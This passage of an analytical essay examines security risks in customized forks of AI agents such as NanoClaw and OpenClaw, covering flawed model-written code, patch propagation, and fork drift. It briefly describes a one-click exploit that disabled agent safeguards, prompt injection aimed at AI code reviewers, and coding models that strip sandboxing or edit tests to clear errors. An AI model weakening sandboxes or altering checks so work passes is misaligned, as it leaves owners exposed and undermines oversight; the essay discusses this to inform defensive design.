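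AI review should still help forks a lot, because they get so little review otherwise. Suppose a tool finds 70% of flaws, whether or not people would have found them. If a fork's owner finds 10% of its flaws alone, the tool would cut the share left from 90% to 27%. If a common program's reviewers find half, the tool would cut the share left from 50% to 15%. The common program would still have a smaller share of its flaws left, but the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 12.

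### Model-written code and models that check it

Per-user code starts with whatever flaws the coding model introduces. In 2021 researchers at New York University gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming tasks prone to common security mistakes, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. Newer models in that test were better at writing working code but not secure code.

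Both tests used tasks where a mistake was likely, so ordinary generated code should have a lower rate of flaws. We can't infer much from either test about the strongest models of late 2026. Shared programs also contain plenty of model-written code now, so these rates alone aren't evidence that forks are less secure. Forks and shared programs differ in who checks the code afterwards.

In a fork, the reviewer is often the model that wrote the code. In the programming-contest experiment described earlier, programs from the same model tended to fail on the same inputs, which gives some reason to worry that a model will miss its own mistakes. Using a different model may help less than one would hope. Researchers who compared more than 350 models in 2025 found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options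 per question, chance alone would give 33%.

But reviewing code is different from answering a question. A model may leave out a check because it is focused on the feature, then notice the omission when asked to look for security problems. Suppose half of its flaws are such oversights and the other half come from a mistaken belief that the code is safe. A second review by the same model could catch the oversights, but ten more might leave the other flaws untouched. We can't infer the real proportions from the successes at curl, because people wrote most of that code.

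A cautious owner could therefore have one company's model write the code and another's review it. In December 2025, Stenberg was trying two different AI reviewers on his own changes to curl. Attackers can also target AI reviewers by putting a prompt injection in a code comment.

### Whether AI coding drains the community

All of this assumes that people will go on maintaining shared code. Koren and colleagues argue that AI coding could make that less worthwhile. They present an economic model that works roughly as follows:

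1. A developer pays to build a program before knowing how good it will be.
2. The developer then decides whether to publish it, which costs more because of packaging, documentation and upkeep.
3. Each user picks a published program and uses it either directly or through an AI agent.
4. Only direct users reward the developer, for example by reading the documentation, offering work or spreading the developer's reputation.

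AI makes programs easier to build, which encourages developers, but it also takes away the users who reward them. In Koren and colleagues' model, the second effect is stronger, and the number of published programs falls by the same percentage as the share of use that goes through AI. If that share is 70%, then with the values they prefer, 70% of published programs disappear, average quality falls by about 5%, and users end up about 36% worse off even though AI has made software easier to use. As many developers would keep building programs as before only if the reward per user fell by no more than 11%, but it falls by 70%.

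They cite some evidence that direct contact is declining. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had little access to it. Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages, has more downloads than ever, but its creator reports that visits to the documentation are down about 40% and revenue close to 80%.

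The predicted decline in development depends heavily on the fourth step. The model would no longer predict it if developers got at least 84% of their income from sources such as grants or company contracts. The model's value for how easily users switch between programs, which is one of its important values, comes from research on video games. The model also doesn't include security review.

AI has brought curl far more reports and proposed changes than before, but the project lacks people with the time and knowledge to judge them. OpenClaw also had many new contributors. Both projects are famous, however, and Koren and colleagues may be closer to the truth about small libraries that agents install without the agents' owners learning the libraries' names.

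Per-user code could also weaken review in a way the model leaves out. An owner who finds a problem in the core can have a coding model fix it in their own fork and never tell anyone, much as Saffron kept the new screen-sharing dialog private. Suppose 10,000 owners each have a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If one in ten of those who notice it reports it, the maintainers will almost certainly hear about it. The chance that they hear about it falls to 63% if one in a hundred reports it, and to about 10% if one in a thousand does.

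NanoClaw's maintainers could have the coding model offer to draft a report whenever it repairs code that came from the core. They would then need a way to sort the reports, or they would soon be in Stenberg's position.

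## How fixes reach customized copies

Finding a flaw protects only the users who get the fix. Users of a common program have to install the fix, and owners of customized forks often have to do more than install it. The argument for shared code assumes that a fix reaches everyone once the maintainers have corrected the flaw.

### One flaw in OpenClaw, from report to update

In January 2026 OpenClaw had a flaw that let a malicious web page take over a user's agent. The program's control page accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it without the user's confirmation, and sent it the token that unlocks the user's own gateway. An attacker with that token could switch off the agent's safeguards and run commands on the user's machine.

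1. The security company depthfirst reported the flaw to the maintainers. Someone else had found and reported it too, according to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026).
2. On 30 January the maintainers released version 2026.1.29, a date given in The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The new version asks the user to confirm before it connects to a different gateway.
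3. On 1 February depthfirst published its explanation, and the flaw entered the US government's catalogue of known vulnerabilities as NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026). Some notices, such as the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, put the disclosure on 3 February.
4. On 2 February the flaw appeared in a database that security scanners use. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists the package's name and marks every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. A scanner can match that entry against a list of installed software and raise an alert without examining any code.
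5. Each user installs the new version. Anyone whose token may have leaked also has to replace it, because the update doesn't cancel a stolen token.

Because the code was shared, every unmodified older installation had the same flaw. Even installations that accepted connections only from the user's own machine were vulnerable, because the victim's browser made the connection for the attacker. The shared code also meant that users needed only one fix, with one version number to check and one instruction to follow. Attackers could read the same announcements, and depthfirst described the whole attack two days after the fix came out.

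### How many installations stayed open

Nobody knows how many users installed the fix, because most run OpenClaw where outsiders can't see it. Several companies counted the installations whose control pages were visible on the internet.

*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the company Hunt.io, found 17,470 exposed installations on 3 February. OpenClaw had earlier been called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and 91% of the pages still had one of those names. Six days later, the company SecurityScorecard reported 40,214 exposed installations, 78% of which had an older name. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a critical review of that scan, says that the releases with older names came before the fix. If so, at least three quarters of the exposed installations still lacked the fix ten days after its release.

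Other figures from the same scan are lower. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations, or 32%, as letting attackers run commands on them. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4% as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 63%. The percentages probably differ because they use different definitions and come from different days, as the company kept updating its count. I trust the order of magnitude, tens of thousands of installations or a little less, more than any one percentage.

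The fall from 91% to 78% doesn't show that many people updated, because the two companies searched in different ways and new users kept installing the current version. SecurityScorecard noted that exposed installations usually decline after a fix, but that OpenClaw's kept growing because so many people were adopting it. *ASTELD* (2026), which collects later tallies, lists more than 500,000 internet-facing installations, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws. That is only 3%, but the number of exploitable installations is no lower than in February.

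*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for another AI program. It used a year of daily scans to track 152,137 internet addresses where people had exposed Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own machine. Across five known vulnerabilities, only 0.43% to 2.90% of addresses with a version older than the fix later showed a newer one. The exposed installations as a group became safer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with newer versions. The update percentages probably understate how often people update, since half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer and a machine can update after its address changes. Still, very few owners seem to have updated an installation that stayed in place.

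So the third step of the shared-code argument is too optimistic, because after a fix comes out, the reach f of the old exploit falls only as fast as people update. If each agent has five contacts and 32% of installations still have the flaw, a worm that exploits it would spread from each infected agent to 1.6 others on average.

### The same repair in a fork

If the flaw had been in the core that NanoClaw's forks inherit, customization would not have lowered f at the start. It could also have made f fall more slowly, because each owner would have had more to do.

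| Step | User of a common program | Fork owner, flaw in the core | Fork owner, flaw in private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | An advisory or scanner alert names the version | Follow news from upstream | Nobody publishes a warning |
| Decide whether it applies | Compare version numbers | Check whether local changes altered or copied the faulty code | Examine the code |
| Get the fix | Install the new version | Merge upstream's change with local ones | Have a coding model write one |
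| Check the result | Rely mostly on the maintainers' tests | Run upstream's tests and the owner's own | Run the owner's own tests, if there are any |

A scanner can still recognize an unmodified package in a fork, such as the Telegram library, but it has no entry for code that exists in only one household. Version numbers are unreliable even for inherited code. An owner who copied a fix by hand may get false alarms because the fork still has the old number. A fork with the new number may contain an old copy of the faulty function under another name. Inherited flaws are also hard to recognize once people have modified the code around them. To find them, Woo, Hong and colleagues, in *MOVERY*, built a tool that searches for the few lines that make a function vulnerable and the few that repair it, instead of comparing whole files.

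The second step also takes time. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. A user of the unmodified program can install the latest version without reading any of them. The owner of a heavily customized OpenClaw fork who spent ten minutes on each would need about 100 hours. They also couldn't always find the fix to copy, since the researchers failed to recover the relevant code change for 130 of the 602. NanoClaw is much smaller, so its owners should have fewer advisories to read.

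A single patch may not fully fix a vulnerability. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines vulnerabilities that took several patches, sometimes because the same mistake occurred in several places and the first patch corrected only one. Users who keep installing new releases get the later patches automatically, but an owner who copied only the first patch into a customized copy would still be exposed.

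### Flaws that phone makers added to Android

Phone makers have long customized Android much as fork owners customize their agents, but on a larger scale. Google publishes the code, and companies such as Samsung and HTC change it to suit their hardware and add their own apps.

In 2013 Lei Wu, Xuxian Jiang and colleagues at North Carolina State University examined ten phones, an older and a newer model from each of five makers. According to NC State's *Many Android Vulnerabilities Can Be Traced to Manufacturer Modifications* (2013), the older phones averaged 22.4 vulnerabilities and the newer ones 18.4. About 60% of the vulnerabilities came from the makers' customizations. Tom's Guide's *Most Android Security Flaws Come from Phone-Maker Apps* puts the share at 64% to 85% for every maker except Sony. The newer Google model, the Nexus 4, had the fewest flaws.

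Customization accounted for 80% of the preinstalled apps but only 60% of the flaws, so the average added app had fewer flaws than the average app that came with Android. This comparison is rough because the apps differed in size, but it suggests that the makers did harm mostly by adding a lot of code. A NanoClaw owner who adds little code and leaves out unused integrations might avoid that harm. However, 85% of the preinstalled apps also had permissions they didn't need, and a coding model could easily repeat that mistake when it connects an agent to a mailbox.

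Some of the changes were deeper, in the drivers, the programs that control hardware such as the camera. *The Peril of Fragmentation* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2014) studied these customized drivers. Zhou told The Register (2015) that the team's report to Samsung and Google covered 69 phone models on which an app could take screenshots, record typing or use the camera without the user's consent.

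Removing code can be dangerous too. Suppose Android gives special access to a backup app with a certain name, and a phone maker leaves that app out of one model but keeps the references to it. A malicious app can then use that name to get the access. The conference talk *DANGEROUS HARE* reported 21,557 likely flaws of this type on the factory versions of 97 popular devices, an average of 222 each. NanoClaw's owners also remove code they don't want, and a coding model might delete a feature but leave a permission meant for it.

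Customizing Android is riskier than customizing a per-user agent in some ways and safer in others. Android is a far larger program than NanoClaw, with more connections to break. But phone makers employ engineers, and outsiders study phones that millions of people own. Google also checks customized versions against some of its requirements, and in 2017 it reorganized Android to separate the makers' components from the rest.

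### Fixes that never reached the fork

The Android studies show how customization adds flaws, but forks can also keep flaws that upstream has already fixed. *PaReco*, by Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues, measured how often this happens. It covered 182 pairs of GitHub projects, each an original and a fork that was still maintained but had not been synchronized for at least six months. For each bug fix in one project, a program looked for the same code in the other. It counted the fix as missed if the other project still had the faulty lines and not the corrected ones.

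The originals had 7,381 fixes. For more than half of these, the program couldn't make a comparison, because the code was in a language it didn't handle or the fork no longer had the file. In another 1,198 cases, it found neither the faulty lines nor the corrected ones. The remaining 2,111 fixes divided as follows:

| State of the fork | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still had the fault | 957 | 45% |
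| Had the corrected code | 1,062 | 50% |
| Had some of each | 92 | 4% |

Of the 182 forks, 72 were missing at least one fix. The missed fixes had been available for 52 weeks on average. In 89% of the pairs, the two projects had no maintainer in common, so usually no one responsible for the fork had seen the fix.

A relevant fix can be hard to notice even when it would be easy to apply. One fork in the study was of QMK, a program that runs inside keyboards. After the two versions separated, the original gained 5,315 changes and the fork gained 117. One of the 5,315 corrected a line that the fork still had in its old form, and the fork's maintainers would have had to find it among all the others.

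These figures cover bug fixes of every kind, and the QMK fix only removed a warning. People may copy security fixes faster. The researchers also selected forks that had stopped synchronizing, so the result doesn't apply to a NanoClaw owner who updates every month. It does show what may happen to an owner who stops updating, and most of these forks probably had maintainers who could read code. *MOVis* (Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) later added a display that puts the faulty and corrected code side by side, because a list of missed fixes gave developers little help in applying them. This display would be little help to a parent who can't program.

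### When upstream keeps changing shape

In *AI slop is hard to fork* (May 2026), the programmer Frank Denis argued that AI is making forks harder to maintain. A fork, he notes, depends on where things are in the original and how the original divides its work. If upstream renames functions and reorganizes files, the fork's changes no longer fit, even if their logic is still right.

Large code reorganizations used to be rare because they took a maintainer a lot of time. A coding model can now make one from a single prompt, but everyone with local changes still has to do a lot of work to merge it. After several painful merges, Denis writes, the owner of a customized copy stops trying to preserve the original quality and just wants the program to run again, and new bugs and vulnerabilities get in. Eventually the owner stops taking updates, keeps repairing the damage, or asks a model to write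 a competing program from scratch.

Denis argues from experience and gives no measurements. His argument is also weaker if a model does the merging, since that takes the owner little time. But the risk of a mistake remains, and it accumulates with each merge. If each merge has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard unnoticed, an owner who merged all 106 versions that OpenClaw released in 230 days would have a 66% chance of at least one such break. An owner who merged once a month would do about eight merges, for an 8% chance. But each merge would be larger, which probably makes mistakes more likely, and a security fix would wait about two weeks on average.

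### NanoClaw's answer

NanoClaw's maintainers try to prevent these conflicts by keeping customizations separate from the core. A good skill mostly adds new files and changes existing ones in as few places as possible. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily, Cohen recommended connecting a skill to the existing code in one place, with about two lines, and putting everything else in new files. The skill should also include a test for each place where it touches the rest of the program, so that a failed test shows where an update has moved something the skill relies on. In return, the maintainers promise to keep the core small and to supply a migration procedure with every change that would break existing forks. According to NanoClaw's customizing guide, direct edits to the core are the one thing this approach can't protect.

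An owner starts an update by typing `/update-nanoclaw` in Claude Code. According to NanoClaw's *Upgrading*, the coding model then saves a backup, lists the upstream changes and tries out the merge to see which files would conflict. The owner can take everything, select particular changes or stop. After the merge, the model resolves any conflicts, builds the program and runs the tests. If something goes wrong, the owner can restore the backup. NanoClaw also won't start if someone has changed its version without using an approved procedure, which should catch updates that stopped halfway.

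This is a serious attempt to solve the problem, and far more than most forks have. But four gaps remain.

The procedure begins only when the owner types the command, so the low update rates for OpenClaw and Ollama are a warning here too.

Updating the core doesn't update the adapters. After the update, the coding model offers to refresh them, and the owner picks which ones. An owner who doesn't refresh the Telegram adapter keeps any flaws in the old copy, but refreshing it overwrites local edits, including any that made it safer.

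The test that comes with each adapter checks that NanoClaw still loads the adapter. NanoClaw's website also describes a check that the restarted program answers a real command, but an insecure program can pass both checks.

Finally, a fix can merge successfully and still leave the fork vulnerable. Suppose the parent asked for school forms to go into a separate folder for each child, and the coding model copied the core's function for saving attachments into a new file and changed it there. The upstream maintainers later discover that the original function uses the sender's file name without checking it, and they add a check. Git merges the fix without a conflict because the parent's copy is in a different file. All the core's tests pass, but the copy still saves a malicious attachment wherever the attacker wants. Putting changes in new files, as advised, makes updates easier, but the updates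 can miss code that was duplicated there. A skill that called the core's function instead of copying it would have received the fix.

For forks that have changed too much to merge, NanoClaw has a second command, `/migrate-nanoclaw`. The coding model writes down what the owner changed and why, then reapplies those changes to a clean copy of the new version. This avoids the "painful conflicts" that merging causes, according to the skill's text, which is reproduced in Open Skill Index's *Nanoclaw migrate-nanoclaw*. It should also remove old copies of core code, provided the model doesn't make new ones. However, a precaution that nobody wrote down could disappear, because the model reproduces only what it recognized as a customization.

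Cohen acknowledged in the interview that users had been frustrated when they pulled updates into forks that had diverged, and that the project was still defining its obligations to fork owners. Cohen's company maintains many forks for its customers and expects to maintain more than anyone else, so it has a strong commercial reason to make updates work.

### Repairs that remove a safeguard

Cohen has also warned that a coding model asked to fix an installation can remove the installation's sandboxing. Suppose the parent's agent can't open a form because the file is in a folder outside its container, and the parent asks Claude Code to fix the error. The model could give the container access to that one folder, but it could also open the parent's whole home folder or run the agent without a container. Any of these changes would fix the error, and the parent would see only that the form now opens.

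NanoClaw's container restrains the agent that reads the mail, but the coding model that edits the harness works outside the container and can change the rules. A similar weakness made the OpenClaw flaw worse, because the stolen token also gave access to the settings for confirmation prompts and sandboxing.

Ordinary tests tend to miss a lost safeguard because they check that the program does what it should. A useful test would try something the safeguard should block, such as reading a file in a forbidden folder from inside the container or sending mail to a stranger without approval, and raise an alarm if the attempt worked. NanoClaw's maintainers could write one set of these tests for all forks. The tests would need to run from an unmodified copy, since a coding model might edit them to get rid of an error.

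Users of a common program can also switch off safeguards, but they normally do it through a setting with a known name, which a security check can look for in every installation. In a fork, the same change could be anywhere in the code.

### Can a coding model port every fix?

Supporters of per-user code can reply that a coding model removes most of this work, because it can read each upstream fix, find the corresponding code in the fork and write a version that fits. If models make it easy to customize code, they should also make it easy to repair the customized copies.

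Researchers have begun to test automated porting on real forks. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) took 14 pairs of projects from the PaReco collection, found fixes that one side had missed up to May 2025, and tried to port them despite differences in structure. As Denis describes, this is difficult because a fix is written for specific lines, and the fork may have moved or renamed that code.

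A patch can apply without closing the hole, so a success rate for applying patches would understate the failures that matter for security. If a ported fix breaks the program, the owner finds out because the agent stops working, but if the program runs and is still vulnerable, probably nobody notices until an attacker does. The suggested patch for curl that would have created a new flaw was a failure of this unnoticed kind, and it was caught by an experienced maintainer, which most forks don't have.

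Suppose, using invented figures, that a model ports each fix to 10,000 forks and fails on 10% of them, visibly breaking the program in 7% and silently leaving the flaw in 3%. If the model tries to port the fix to every fork automatically, 1,000 stay vulnerable, and 300 of them have owners who think the flaw is fixed. If 32% of owners never start the update, 3,200 forks stay vulnerable for that reason and another 680 because the port fails. In this example, automatic porting helps much more with a single fix than a more accurate model would.

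Silent failures add up over many fixes, however. If each fix silently fails on 3% of forks, then after 20 fixes, 46% of forks would have at least one hole that their owners believed was closed, assuming the failures were independent and nobody repaired them later. When everyone runs the same program, an incomplete fix leaves them all exposed at once, but one person who notices can get it corrected for everyone.

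Automatic porting also gives whoever controls the upstream code great power over the forks. A program that rewrites each fork whenever the core changes would install a backdoor like the one in xz as readily as a fix. Staggered updates would limit the damage from a bad change, but they would also leave some forks vulnerable after a fix is announced, when attackers can learn about the flaw from the announcement.

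The most practical way to catch silent failures may be for upstream to publish a harmless version of the attack with each fix. The owner's coding model would run it before and after the repair. For CVE-2026-25253, the test could give the control page an unfamiliar gateway address and check that no token left the machine. This would work even if the owner had renamed or moved the functions. If such tests caught nine out of ten silent failures, the share of forks with a hidden hole after 20 fixes would fall from 46% to about 6%. Attackers could learn from the tests, though they can often learn as much from the fix itself.

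Such tests could also partly replace the missing advisories for private code. A test that sends a hostile attachment name would work on the parent's copied function, even though no scanner has an entry for that function. But upstream maintainers would have to guess which mistakes coding models tend to make, and their tests would miss any flaw that only one fork has.
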